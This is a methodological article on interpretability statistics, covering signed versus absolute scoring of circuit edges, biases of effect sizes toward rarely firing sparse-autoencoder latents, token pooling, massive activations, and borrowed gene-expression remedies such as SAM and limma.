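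A component with a negative score therefore works against the chosen output on the chosen inputs, but it may still be important and helpful to the model in general. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that look only for positive components will miss heads like this one and explain the model's behavior badly.

The score also depends on the rest of the model. The negative heads have much less to suppress without the name movers. When McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers, later parts of the model compensated for some of the loss, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of that compensation.

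Sign conventions also differ between papers. Syed and colleagues score an edge by taking the logit difference after corrupting the edge and subtracting the logit difference before, so edges from name movers mostly get negative scores and edges from negative name movers mostly get positive ones. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which gives helpful edges positive scores. Anyone who assumed the MIB convention and sorted Syed and colleagues' signed scores from highest to lowest would put the suppressing edges at the top.

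### Two rankings in one benchmark

MIB uses both signed and absolute rankings. It tests a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with activations from an altered prompt, then calculating

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. A circuit that leaves out suppressing components can score above 1.

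Mueller and colleagues found that earlier researchers had used faithfulness for two different goals, and sometimes chose components for one goal and graded them by the other. They split it into two measures:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. It suits a researcher looking for the components that support a behavior. MIB builds these circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores.
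- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and zero is best. It suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does on a task, including what it does badly. MIB builds these circuits from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Suppose six edges contribute +5, −4, −3, +2, +1.5 and +1 to the logit difference, and these contributions add up. The full model's logit difference is then 2.5. The top three edges by signed score give 8.5, for a faithfulness of 8.5/2.5 = 3.4. The top three by absolute score give 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, so that circuit assigns a higher logit to the wrong answer than to the right one.

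The choice can matter nearly as much in real models. For Gemma-2 2B on the indirect-object task, the benchmark's most successful scoring method produced edge scores that were used to build circuits both with and without their signs. On average, the circuits built from signed scores preferred the right name 3.2 times as strongly as the full model (CPR 3.20), while those built from absolute scores differed from the full model by only 4% (CMD 0.04). For Llama-3.1 8B on arithmetic, the same method had a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD that rounded to zero. Ignoring the sign probably changes little there, which would make sense if few edges work strongly against the right answer.

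Wu and colleagues give a reason to prefer absolute scores when the goal is to match the model. If contributions add up, leaving out an edge changes the output by the size of its contribution, whatever the sign, so the edges with the largest contributions in absolute size should be included first. They prove that conductance, the existing score their method builds on, always ranks the separate parts of such a sum this way, but the integrated-gradients score behind the leading MIB method may not.

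But that argument applies only to omitting one edge at a time. When a circuit omits several edges, their signed errors add. In the six-edge example, the absolute ranking omits the +2, +1.5 and +1 edges, for a total error of 4.5. It ranks every edge correctly but still produces a poor three-edge circuit. The signed ranking does worse, with an error of 6.

### Mixing positive and negative edges

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) describe their entry to the shared task, which used a compromise between the two rankings. They first checked how stable the signs were by scoring edges on 10 samples of the data, ignoring edges whose average score was almost exactly zero. The score changed sign between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

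These percentages depend on the number of samples. If an edge's average is two standard errors from zero, each sample has about a 2% chance of giving it the opposite sign. Ten independent samples would include both signs 21% of the time, and 100 samples would do so 90% of the time. An unstable sign means the average is small compared with its uncertainty. It doesn't necessarily mean the edge has opposite effects on different inputs.

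The team also noticed that ranking by absolute score can select too many negative edges, as in the six-edge example. Their positive–negative ratio rule reserves part of the circuit for positive edges. For a circuit of k edges and a ratio r:

1. Take the r × k edges with the highest positive scores.
2. Fill the remaining places with the largest absolute scores among the edges left over, whatever their sign.

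With three places, two of them reserved, the rule would pick +5, +2 and then −4. Their total is 3 and the faithfulness is 1.2, much closer to 1 than under either simple ranking.

On real models, the results were mixed. The experiments combined the rule with integer linear programming (ILP), which searches for the best set of edges as a whole, while the usual greedy method adds one edge at a time. The table shows CMD, where lower is better.

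| Task and model | Greedy, validation | Greedy + ratio, validation | ILP, validation | ILP + ratio, validation | Greedy, test | ILP + ratio, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.0411 | 0.0221 | 0.0370 | 0.0370 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0217 | 0.0242 | 0.0242 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0606 | 0.0646 | 0.0590 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 |
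| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1484 | 0.1348 | 0.1348 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1058 | 0.1253 | 0.1047 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0548 | 0.0477 | 0.0477 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 |

Adding the ratio rule to the greedy method nearly halved the distance for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, where the negative name movers are found. The rule helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three. The team chose the ratios using the same validation data, so the scores probably overstate how well the rule works.

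On the test data, the combined method beat greedy selection in four cases, each by less than 5%. In all four, ILP had the same validation score with and without the ratio, so the ratio probably had little to do with the improvement. The ratio improved ILP's validation score only in the first two Gemma-2 cases, where the combined method did worse than greedy selection on the test data.

Arad and colleagues, who organized the shared task, suggest that combining edges with positive scores and edges with high-magnitude scores, and removing inconsistent edges, may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. On their private test data, the Technion entry usually matched or beat the strongest existing method. However, for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, its circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the existing method.

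### A confidence interval that shrinks with more computation

The inconsistent edges in that suggestion are ones the team removed with a bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling. From N inputs, they drew N at random with replacement, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and calculated each edge's average score. They repeated this τ times, usually 10. For each edge they took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the τ averages and formed what they describe as a 95% confidence interval:

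μ ± 1.96 × σ/√τ

They kept an edge only if its whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold, on the same side as its mean.

Dividing by √τ is a mistake if the interval is supposed to show how uncertain an edge's score is. Each of the τ values is an average over N inputs, so their standard deviation already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by √τ gives the uncertainty from running only τ resamples, which can be made arbitrarily small by running more resamples without collecting new inputs.

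With 10 resamples, the interval is about a third of the proper width. If the threshold is zero and the averages are roughly normal, an edge with no true effect should pass the filter about 5% of the time. With this formula, it passes about 57% of the time with 10 resamples, 63% with 15 and 95% with 1,000. Adding resamples therefore makes the filter less strict, when it should only make the team's estimate of the interval more precise.

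Adding the filter to the greedy method improved CPR in all six validation cases, for example from 2.26 to 2.62 for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task. For the same model and task, however, it worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285, possibly because many of the removed edges had small effects that mattered in combination.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried 5 and 15 resamples. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, CPR fell from 1.39 with 5 resamples to 1.25 with 10 and 1.08 with 15, while for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task it rose slightly each time. A corrected filter would use μ ± 1.96σ, so extra resamples would make the interval more stable without steadily narrowing it. Méloux and colleagues go further and recommend repeating the whole search on each resample. When they did this 100 times per task and model, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, meaning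 they shared just over half of the edges found in either.

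## Does dividing by the variance favor units that rarely fire?

Unit D is the invented latent with a value of 10 on five of 100 target inputs and zero on everything else. It ranks below A by signed difference but above A by Cohen's d. Dividing by a measure of spread therefore seems to help units that rarely fire. It reduces their disadvantage against other units on the same scale but doesn't remove it. How much it helps depends on which spread researchers divide by.

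Most SAE latents rarely fire. In OpenAI's emergent misalignment study, 64 of 2.1 million latents were active on any one token, so the average latent was active on about one token in 33,000. Latents also differ in how often they fire. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), 99.3% of the latents in the baseline SAE were active at some point in a million tokens, but 75% fired less often than the stricter of two thresholds for "near-dead" latents.

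### The score of a rarely firing unit

Suppose a unit has the value m on a share p of target inputs and zero on all other inputs, including every control. Its average on target inputs is pm and its average on controls is zero, so

signed difference = pm

Its variance on target inputs is the average of its squared values minus the square of its average, pm² − p²m² = p(1 − p)m². Its variance on controls is zero. With groups of equal size, the pooled variance is half the target variance, apart from a small correction for sample size. Therefore

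d = pm / (m × √(p(1 − p)/2)) = √(2p/(1 − p))

The firing value m cancels out of d, so a unit that fires at 1,000 has the same d as one that fires equally often at 0.1. When p is small, d is close to √(2p), so if one unit fires 100 times less often than another with the same m, its signed difference is 100 times smaller but its d is only about 10 times smaller.

| Share of target inputs (p) | Signed difference if m = 10 | Cohen's d | AUROC |
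|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.5005 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.505 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.525 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 33% | 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.41 | 0.75 |

At 1%, the rare unit has a lower d than a dense unit (one active on nearly every input) whose average shifts by only 0.15 standard deviations. But as with D and A, a firing of the rare unit is much stronger evidence of the condition than a typical value of the dense unit.

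Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) can even lower the rank of a unit that rarely fires. If the unit fires at 100 on 1% of target inputs, its signed difference is 1. A dense unit with an SD of 1 might have a signed difference of only 0.15. The rare unit ranks first by signed difference because its firing value is large, but second by d because the firing value scales both the difference and the SD, and so cancels.

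A constant firing value is also the best case. If the nonzero values vary, with an SD equal to c times their average, then

d = √(2p/(1 + c² − p))

With c = 1 and p = 1%, d falls from 0.14 to 0.10. Requiring a minimum d therefore also sets a minimum firing rate. With equal groups, a unit that never fires on controls must fire on at least 4.3% of target inputs to reach a d of 0.3, and on at least 20% to reach an AUROC of 0.6, with ties counted as half. When Ma and colleagues compared d with AUROC and the firing-rate ratio, they selected only latents that met both minimums. This excluded latents that fired on less than a fifth of the reasoning texts, even from the ranking by ratio, which limited how much the rankings could differ.

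For Welch's t, the number of firings matters more than the rate. If the unit fires on k of n target inputs, its average is km/n and its sample variance is m²k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). The controls add nothing to the standard error, which is the square root of that variance divided by n. So

t = √(k(n − 1)/(n − k))

In a large sample this is close to √k. Four firings give a t of about 2 and 25 firings about 5, so rare units have difficulty passing a strict significance threshold. A single firing gives a t of exactly 1, regardless of its value or the number of inputs. But one value of 500 among 100 target inputs produces a signed difference of 5, which would put the unit ahead of A.

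### Which spread to divide by

Pooled d divides by the spread within the two conditions being compared, but researchers could divide the same difference by other spreads. The table shows the results for D and A, assuming that D fires on 0.01% of inputs in a general text corpus and that A's SD is 8 there too.

| SD used as the divisor | D's SD | D's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target inputs | 2.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
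| Both conditions, pooled | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| General corpus | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Control inputs | 0 | Infinite | 0.25 |

A stays at 0.25 throughout, while D ranges from just below 0.25 to infinity. If a unit has activation m when it fires, and fires at rate p on target inputs and rate q in the general corpus, its SD in the general corpus is about m√q and its score is about p/√q. The score therefore rises when the unit fires more often on target inputs, but also when it fires less often in the general corpus.

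The corpus version of d measures how large the difference is relative to the unit's usual variation, and suits a search for latents specific to an unusual behavior. But it needs a large corpus. In 10,000 inputs, a unit with a firing rate of 0.01% would fire once on average, and would have a 37% chance of not firing at all, which would make the score infinite. In a million inputs it would fire about 100 times, enough to estimate the SD to within about 5%.

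Dividing by the control SD makes the same problem worse, because control sets are usually small. A unit with a true control firing rate of 1% has a 37% chance of staying at zero on all of 100 controls. Its control SD would then be zero, and its score infinite, only because the sample is small.

*Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) uses a score to find neurons in a multimodal model that respond to events in clips. The score divides a neuron's variance in a pool containing events by its variance in a reference pool, then multiplies the result by its SD in the event pool. If the general corpus were the reference, D's variance ratio would be about 475, compared with 1 for A. Multiplying by the SD brings back a preference for neurons with large values. After selecting neurons, the method divides each one's activations by its reference SD so that neurons with large activations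 don't dominate the next step.

Standardizing individual activations favors units that rarely fire more directly. If a unit fires at a constant value on a fraction q of a corpus, that value is √((1 − q)/q) SDs above the unit's average. This is about 10 SDs at a firing rate of 1% and 100 SDs at 0.01%. Consistent with this, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that SAE neurons with high Z-scores generally fired on about 1% of inputs.

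Firing-rate ratios depend on the reference in a similar way. D's ratio is infinite against the controls and 500 against the general corpus. Against the controls, D's rank also depends on the constant added to both rates, which Ma and colleagues set at 0.01. Compare D with a unit that fires on 50% of target inputs and 10% of controls:

| Constant added to both rates | D's ratio | Other unit's ratio |
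|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3 |

With a constant of 0.01, a unit that never fires on controls has a ratio of 1 + 100p, where p is the fraction of target inputs on which it fires. The ratio is 2 if the unit fires on 1% of target inputs and only 1.1 if it fires on 0.1%. The constant therefore sets a firing rate on target inputs below which no unit can score well.

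### How pooling over tokens changes rarity

So far, p has been a share of inputs. When the inputs are texts, that share depends on how researchers pool over tokens. If they take the maximum, one firing anywhere makes the unit active on the whole text. Suppose it fires on each token with probability r, independently of the other tokens. In a text of L tokens,

chance of firing at least once = 1 − (1 − r)^L

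A unit that fires on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 87% of 200-token texts, but in only 18% of 20-token texts. If the target texts have 200 tokens and the controls have 20, the unit will appear selective for the target condition even though it fires on the same share of tokens in both. If its activation is the same every time it fires, its d would be 1.9 and its AUROC 0.84.

Dense units have the same problem. The highest of 20 values drawn from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 SDs above the mean, while the highest of 200 is 2.75 SDs above it.

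Averaging over tokens removes the length effect from the expected signed difference and from d, but not from AUROC. In this example, most short texts have an average of exactly zero, while most long texts have a small positive average. A random target text therefore usually scores higher than a random control, and the AUROC is 0.76.

Ma and colleagues chose the maximum partly to reduce sensitivity to text length. It is less sensitive than a sum, but for a rarely firing latent it is more sensitive than an average. They also cut their texts into chunks of 64 tokens, which largely avoids the problem by making the lengths equal. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens fires at least once in about 47% of chunks that long.

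Real firings are not independent. If they came in runs of ten tokens, a 200-token text would behave more like 20 independent blocks, and the 87% would fall to about 18%. So two latents with the same token rate can have very different firing rates after pooling.

Taking the maximum also changes which latents show a contrast. In each row of this table, the token rate is twice as high in the target condition, and every text has 200 tokens.

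| Token rate, target and control | Texts with a firing, target and control | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 18.1% and 9.5% | 8.6 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 86.6% and 63.3% | 23.3 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 99.996% and 99.4% | 0.6 |

The most common unit almost disappears from the ranking by firing rate because it fires somewhere in nearly every text. When *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared pooling methods on Gemma-3-27B, max pooling saturated, with results close to 1.0 in every condition. Averages were erratic across layers, and only the last token's activations clearly separated the conditions from their baselines. Using the last token avoids pooling, but it misses a latent that fires only earlier in the text.

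The order of encoding and averaging also matters. *SLAM* (2026), which looks for latents that track sentence structure, runs the SAE on each token and then averages the latents. Averaging the model's activations first would give the SAE an input unlike the single-token activations it was trained on.

Length differences are common. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared math problems, which require reasoning, with short factual questions, which require recall. Token length alone predicted the category very strongly, and matching each reasoning example with a recall example of nearly the same length left only 20 usable examples. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) found that AUROCs for detecting unusual texts were strong overall but not among texts of similar length. Matching also left only 30% of the valid inputs from one spam dataset, so the matched result describes only part of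 the data. Cutting texts to a common length keeps more examples but discards the text after the cut.

### Units with very large values

The signed difference has the opposite bias, favoring units with large values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a few coordinates in language models whose values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical activations. These values are concentrated at a single token position and change little from one input to the next. Activation size also differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B.

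Like A, such a coordinate can rank first by signed difference even when it shifts by only a small fraction of its SD. Dividing by the spread usually corrects this, but text length can also affect these coordinates. If a coordinate is 8,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere, its average is 400 in a 20-token text and 40 in a 200-token text. If text length differed between conditions but was nearly constant within each, these averages would hardly vary within a condition, and d would be huge. The maximum would be 8,000 in both conditions.

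Leaving out the first token may solve this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that leaving it out reduced the share of activation variance along the single largest direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that one coordinate held 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1 but had little influence at the token where the study measured refusal. Researchers therefore need to check for massive activations at the positions they compare.

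SAEs can turn one massive direction into many misleading latents. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs with different random seeds on each of ten models. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they zeroed each one in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

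The SAEs in the main experiments were trained with an objective that limits how many latents can be active at once but not how large their activations can be. One latent pointing along the massive direction can reconstruct it, but so can several that point only partly along it, if their parts outside that direction cancel. Each training run finds a different combination. Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the latent looks important. In four models, removing only the part of each latent outside the massive direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage caused by removing the whole latent.

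This study used ablation to rank latents, not a difference between conditions. But latents that reconstruct such a large direction must have large activations, so they would probably distort a ranking by signed difference too, especially if the conditions differ in length.

Delisle and Tan tested two remedies. The first removes the massive direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The second keeps the existing SAE but excludes latents that are partly aligned with the direction. This excluded at most 4% of the latents in use and raised the share with a match to 77.5–96%.

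The second remedy also helped a little with steering. Each steering attempt changed the activations of five latents from the top 50 to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". No combination from the original top 50 worked in any of the three models. Excluding the aligned latents raised the success rate to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Combining a raw difference with an effect size

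Since the signed difference and d have different weaknesses, some researchers use both. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked for "safety neurons" by comparing harmful and harmless questions. They select a neuron if it meets either of two conditions:

- Its signed difference is more than two SDs above the average difference in its layer.
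- Its d is above 1.0.

They added d because a neuron that activates extremely strongly on one harmful question can have a large average difference. But the rule takes the union of the two sets, so such a neuron still passes on the first condition, and adding d can only bring in more neurons. To remove the outliers, they would need to require both conditions. The main text of the paper describes the rule that way, but the formulas in its appendix use the union.

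Suppose the differences in a layer have a mean of zero and an SD of 0.5, so the first threshold is 1. A passes because its difference is 2, and B passes because its d is 2. A neuron with a value of 500 on one of 100 inputs also passes because its difference is 5, although its d is 0.14. D fails both conditions. If the rule required both, none of the four would pass.

The second condition also excludes units that fire rarely. A unit that never fires on controls must fire on at least a third of the target inputs to reach a d of 1, so a rarer unit can pass only if its values are large enough to meet the first condition.

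The first threshold depends on the other neurons in the layer. Dividing every difference by the same SD doesn't change the ranking within a layer. If the differences are normally distributed, about 2.3% of neurons will pass even when none responds to harm. One neuron with a very large difference can also raise the threshold so much that the others no longer pass. In a layer of 10,000 neurons whose differences have an SD of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.2. If one of those neurons had a difference of 100 instead, the threshold would be about 2.

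Liang and colleagues also tried training a simple classifier to recognize harmful questions and keeping the neurons with the largest positive weights. On Llama-3.2-1B, their editing method reduced the share of unsafe answers from 28.3% to 17.5% with the union rule's neurons and to 14.9% with the classifier's. Editing the union rule's neurons helped, but this comparison is no reason to prefer that rule.

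*SLAM* instead multiplies three statistics: the absolute difference in averages, the share of text pairs in which the latent is more active on the target text, and a measure of consistency across five subject areas. This penalizes rare latents much more. If a latent fires in a share p of target texts and never in controls, the first factor is proportional to p and the second equals p, so their product is proportional to p². A latent that fires 100 times less often therefore scores 10,000 times lower, before accounting for consistency.

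### Two remedies from gene-expression research

Biologists had a related problem when they began measuring thousands of genes at once with only a few samples. Some genes varied very little across samples, often by chance, which gave them a large t-statistic even when their activity had hardly changed. Ranking by the raw difference avoided this but favored noisy genes.

Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, proposed a compromise known as SAM. It adds a constant s₀ to the standard error:

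SAM score = (m₁ − m₂) / (standard error + s₀)

With s₀ at zero this is an ordinary t-statistic, and as s₀ grows the ranking approaches the ranking by signed difference. Tusher and colleagues chose the constant that made the variability of the scores depend as little as possible on the genes' spread. For units A, B and D, with 100 inputs per condition, the choice of constant gives three different rankings:

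| s₀ | A | B | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 14.14 | 2.28 | B, D, A |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.57 | B, A, D |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.19 | A, D, B |

B loses the most because its standard error is only 0.014. Whether it should lose its place depends on whether such a small change on a small scale has much effect on the model's behavior, which the activations alone can't show.

Tusher and colleagues tested SAM on about 6,800 genes in human cells, with four measurements after radiation and four without it. At their strictest threshold, they estimated that 18% of the selected genes were false positives, compared with 28% without the constant. When they selected genes by the ratio of average activity instead, the estimates were 73–84%. Only five of the 57 genes ranked highest by that ratio were among the 46 that SAM selected. A separate laboratory method contradicted SAM's result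 for one of 11 genes picked at random from its list.

Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, adjusts the variance instead. This method, available in the software package limma, moves each gene's variance toward a typical value estimated from all the genes:

moderated variance = (w × s² + w₀ × v₀) / (w + w₀)

Here s² is the gene's own variance, v₀ is the typical variance, and w is the degrees of freedom of s², which is 198 with 100 inputs per condition. The weight w₀ is larger when the genes have similar variances. The moderated t is the usual t-statistic with this combined variance in place of s². It equals the ordinary t when w₀ is zero and ranks genes by the raw difference when w₀ is infinite.

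Smyth simulated 15,000 genes, of which 300 truly differed, and measured how well each statistic ranked those 300 above the rest. When the genes had very different variances, the moderated t had an AUROC of 0.753, the ordinary t 0.748 and the raw difference 0.688. When the variances were almost equal, the moderated t and the raw difference both reached 0.771, ahead of the ordinary t at 0.750. The simulated data followed the moderated t's assumptions, but a zebrafish experiment with only four measurements per gene also supported the method. The moderated t ranked the mutated gene first and one of its known targets second, whereas neither of the other statistics did.

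Limma makes less difference when there are many inputs. The estimates of w₀ in Smyth's two real datasets were about 4. At that value, the typical variance gets 18% of the weight with 10 inputs per condition and 2% with 100. But 2% still matters for B because its own variance is only 0.01. If the typical variance were 1, B's t would fall from 14.1 to 8.2, while A's and D's would hardly change.

Latents fit the method's assumptions poorly. Their variances can differ by orders of magnitude, which would make w₀ small and leave most scores close to the ordinary t. Limma also estimates the typical variance from the logarithms of the latents' variances, so researchers would have to exclude latents that never fired because their variance is zero.

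Both methods make the score depend on the firing value again. With five firings in 100 target inputs, the ordinary t is 2.28 for any value of m. With s₀ at 0.1, the SAM score is 0.41 if the unit fires at 1, 1.57 if it fires at 10 and 2.18 if it fires at 100. The constant therefore moves units that fire rarely and weakly down the ranking, and leaves rare units that fire strongly almost where they were. But it can only lower a score, so a unit with a single firing would still score below 1, however strongly it fired.

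## How often do different statistics pick different components?

No one appears to have published a broad survey of how often contrast statistics disagree on the same activations. The direct evidence consists of one comparison of SAE latents, a few comparisons of neurons in older language models, and some work on genes. More studies compare methods that start from different values, such as activations, weights or gradients. Those methods can disagree because they measure different properties of a component, so low overlap between the components they pick is weak evidence about the effect of the choice of statistic.

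### How to measure the overlap

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. It is the ordinary correlation between the components' positions in one list and their positions in the other. If there are no ties,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6Σg² / (N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of components and g is the number of places a component moves between the lists. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For units A to E, the rankings by signed difference and by Cohen's d have a correlation of 0.6, and the rankings by signed and absolute difference have one of −0.6.

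Researchers who keep only the top k components need to compare the selected sets, usually with the Jaccard index (the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one). The index depends on k. For the same five units, the sets chosen by signed difference and by d have an index of 0 when k is 1, one third when k is 2, and 1 when k is 3.

The index is lower than the share of each list that the two have in common. For lists of equal length,

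shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

so a Jaccard index J of 0.5 means that each list shares two thirds of its members with the other.

Even random lists overlap. Two random sets of k components out of N have k²/N members in common on average. Dividing this by the size of their union, 2k − k²/N, gives

chance Jaccard ≈ k / (2N − k)

| Selection | Expected in common | Chance Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30% | 30% of each list | 0.18 |
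| 100 of 768 neurons | 13 | 0.07 |
| Any 1% | 1% of each list | 0.005 |
| 100 of 16,384 latents | 0.6 | 0.003 |

Two sets that each contain 30% of the components would have a Jaccard index of about 0.18 by chance. For two lists of 100 latents out of 16,384, the same index would mean about 30 shared latents, compared with the 0.6 expected by chance.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, divide the observed index by its chance level and call the result the lift. This makes it easy to see whether an overlap beats chance, but the highest possible lift also depends on k and N. It is about 49 for the top 10 of 250 latents and only 5.7 for any two 30% sets. Lifts are comparable only when the lists are a similar share of the whole.

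Two rankings can have a high Spearman correlation but completely different top sets. For example, if two rankings of 10,000 components differ only in that the first 100 are swapped with the next 100, keeping the order within each block, their top-100 sets have no members in common, but the correlation is 0.99999. Conversely, if two rankings agree on the first 100 and order the other 9,900 at random, the Jaccard index of their top-100 sets is 1, but the correlation is about 0.03.

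Latents that never fire can also inflate the correlation. The absolute difference and mutual information are both zero for such a latent, so if half of all latents never fire, both rankings tie that half at the bottom. The correlation would then be about 0.86 even if the two orderings of the active latents were unrelated. Leaving out inactive latents before calculating the correlation avoids this problem.

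### How far apart should two statistics be?

Without a survey, a simple model gives a rough idea of what to expect. A unit's signed difference equals its d multiplied by its pooled SD, so how much the two rankings differ depends on how much the SD varies across units. The model assumes that, among units more active on target inputs, d and the SD are independent and log-normally distributed.

| Variation in SDs compared with variation in d | Spearman correlation | Shared in top 30% | Shared in top 1% |
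|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.89 | 79% | 53% |
| The same | 0.69 | 64% | 27% |
| Twice as much | 0.43 | 50% | 10% |

Short lists of top-ranked components differ much more between statistics than long lists do. Even when two statistics have a correlation of 0.89, switching from one to the other changes nearly half of the components in the top 1%.

Because SAE latents vary so much in scale, the bottom row may be closest to a ranking of raw latent activations. However, the assumption that SD and d are independent probably fails, because a latent's firing rate affects both.

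### Different statistics on the same values

Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison while looking for latents involved in reasoning. They chose the top 100 latents in one layer of Gemma-3-4B three times, by d, by AUROC and by the ratio of firing rates, with everything else unchanged. They calculated the Jaccard index for each pair of lists and described the overlap as substantial in every case.

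The lists of 100 latents chosen by AUROC and by firing-rate ratio have the same reported average d (0.830) and average AUROC (0.667). The AUROC list has the highest average AUROC possible for 100 latents from the pool, so the two lists are probably almost identical, unless one set of figures was copied by mistake. The list chosen by d has an average d of 0.892, so it must contain some different latents.

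However, every latent had to pass a significance test and meet a minimum d and AUROC, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If 200 latents had passed, two random lists of 100 would have a Jaccard index of 0.33, compared with 0.003 for lists drawn from all 16,384. In Gemma-2-9B, the results for one dataset cover only 78 latents, apparently because only those passed the filters. If so, any of the three statistics would have returned the same 78.

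Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the statistic. Ma and colleagues ranked latents by d twice, once using hard math problems with worked solutions and once using reasoning about general questions. In the layer where they compared statistics, the two top-100 lists shared only 16 latents, a Jaccard index of 0.087. Across six combinations of model and layer, the index ranged from 0.058 to 0.190. These overlaps are far above chance, but switching datasets would still have replaced 68 to 89 of the 100 candidates.

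*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) also compares statistics computed on the same values. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to grammatical categories such as plural nouns. Two of their methods use only a neuron's activations on each word. One takes the difference between the neuron's average activation on words in the category and its average on other words. The other marks the words on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, then calculates the Jaccard index between those words and the words in the category. In BERT, a 2018 language model, the two methods' top-ranked neurons overlapped by at most 30%.

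They also tried dividing the difference in averages by the neuron's range, its highest value minus its lowest on words in the category. The neurons this version picked overlapped more with those picked by the plain difference than with those picked by any other method. Neurons in one layer of BERT probably vary less in scale than SAE latents, so rescaling them should change the ranking less.

Gene studies found larger disagreements. In Tusher and colleagues' radiation study, the ratio of average activity and SAM both selected just five of the same genes, a Jaccard index of 0.05. Random lists of the same lengths would have shared 0.4 genes on average, so the overlap was well above chance, but a biologist would still have investigated mostly different genes depending on which list they used. The fold-change and t lists in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*, which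 used data from the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, also overlapped little.

Statistics computed on the same data picked nearly the same components in some comparisons and almost entirely different ones in others. They disagreed only slightly when researchers had filtered the candidate components and compared statistics that all measure separation. The disagreement was large when researchers compared a measure of size with one that divides by noise, which is where the formulas predict the biggest differences.

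### When the statistics agree on the wrong latents

Agreement between statistics doesn't show that the label on a component is right. Ma and colleagues tested such labels by inserting a few words into text that involved no reasoning. For each candidate latent, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They added three of these tokens, or one or two short phrases, to 64-token passages and measured how much the latent's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting the text and kept the strongest effect.

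In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents chosen by d responded to at least one kind of insertion. In two further combinations, 43% did. A latent counted as responding if its d reached 0.2, which should rarely happen by chance with 500 passages in each group. In the main combinations, 23% to 66% of the latents reached a d of 0.8.

In the layer used to compare the three statistics, 90 of the 100 latents chosen using d responded to inserted tokens, as did 95 of those chosen using AUROC and 96 of those chosen using firing-rate ratio, so switching from d to either of the other two would not have exposed the problem.

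All three statistics compare the same latents on the same two sets of texts, so if the reasoning texts contain more phrases like "let's break down", a latent that detects such phrases will separate the two sets by any of the three measures. If the statistics agree, the result isn't due to a quirk of one formula, such as sensitivity to outliers, but it could still come from a flaw in the comparison itself.

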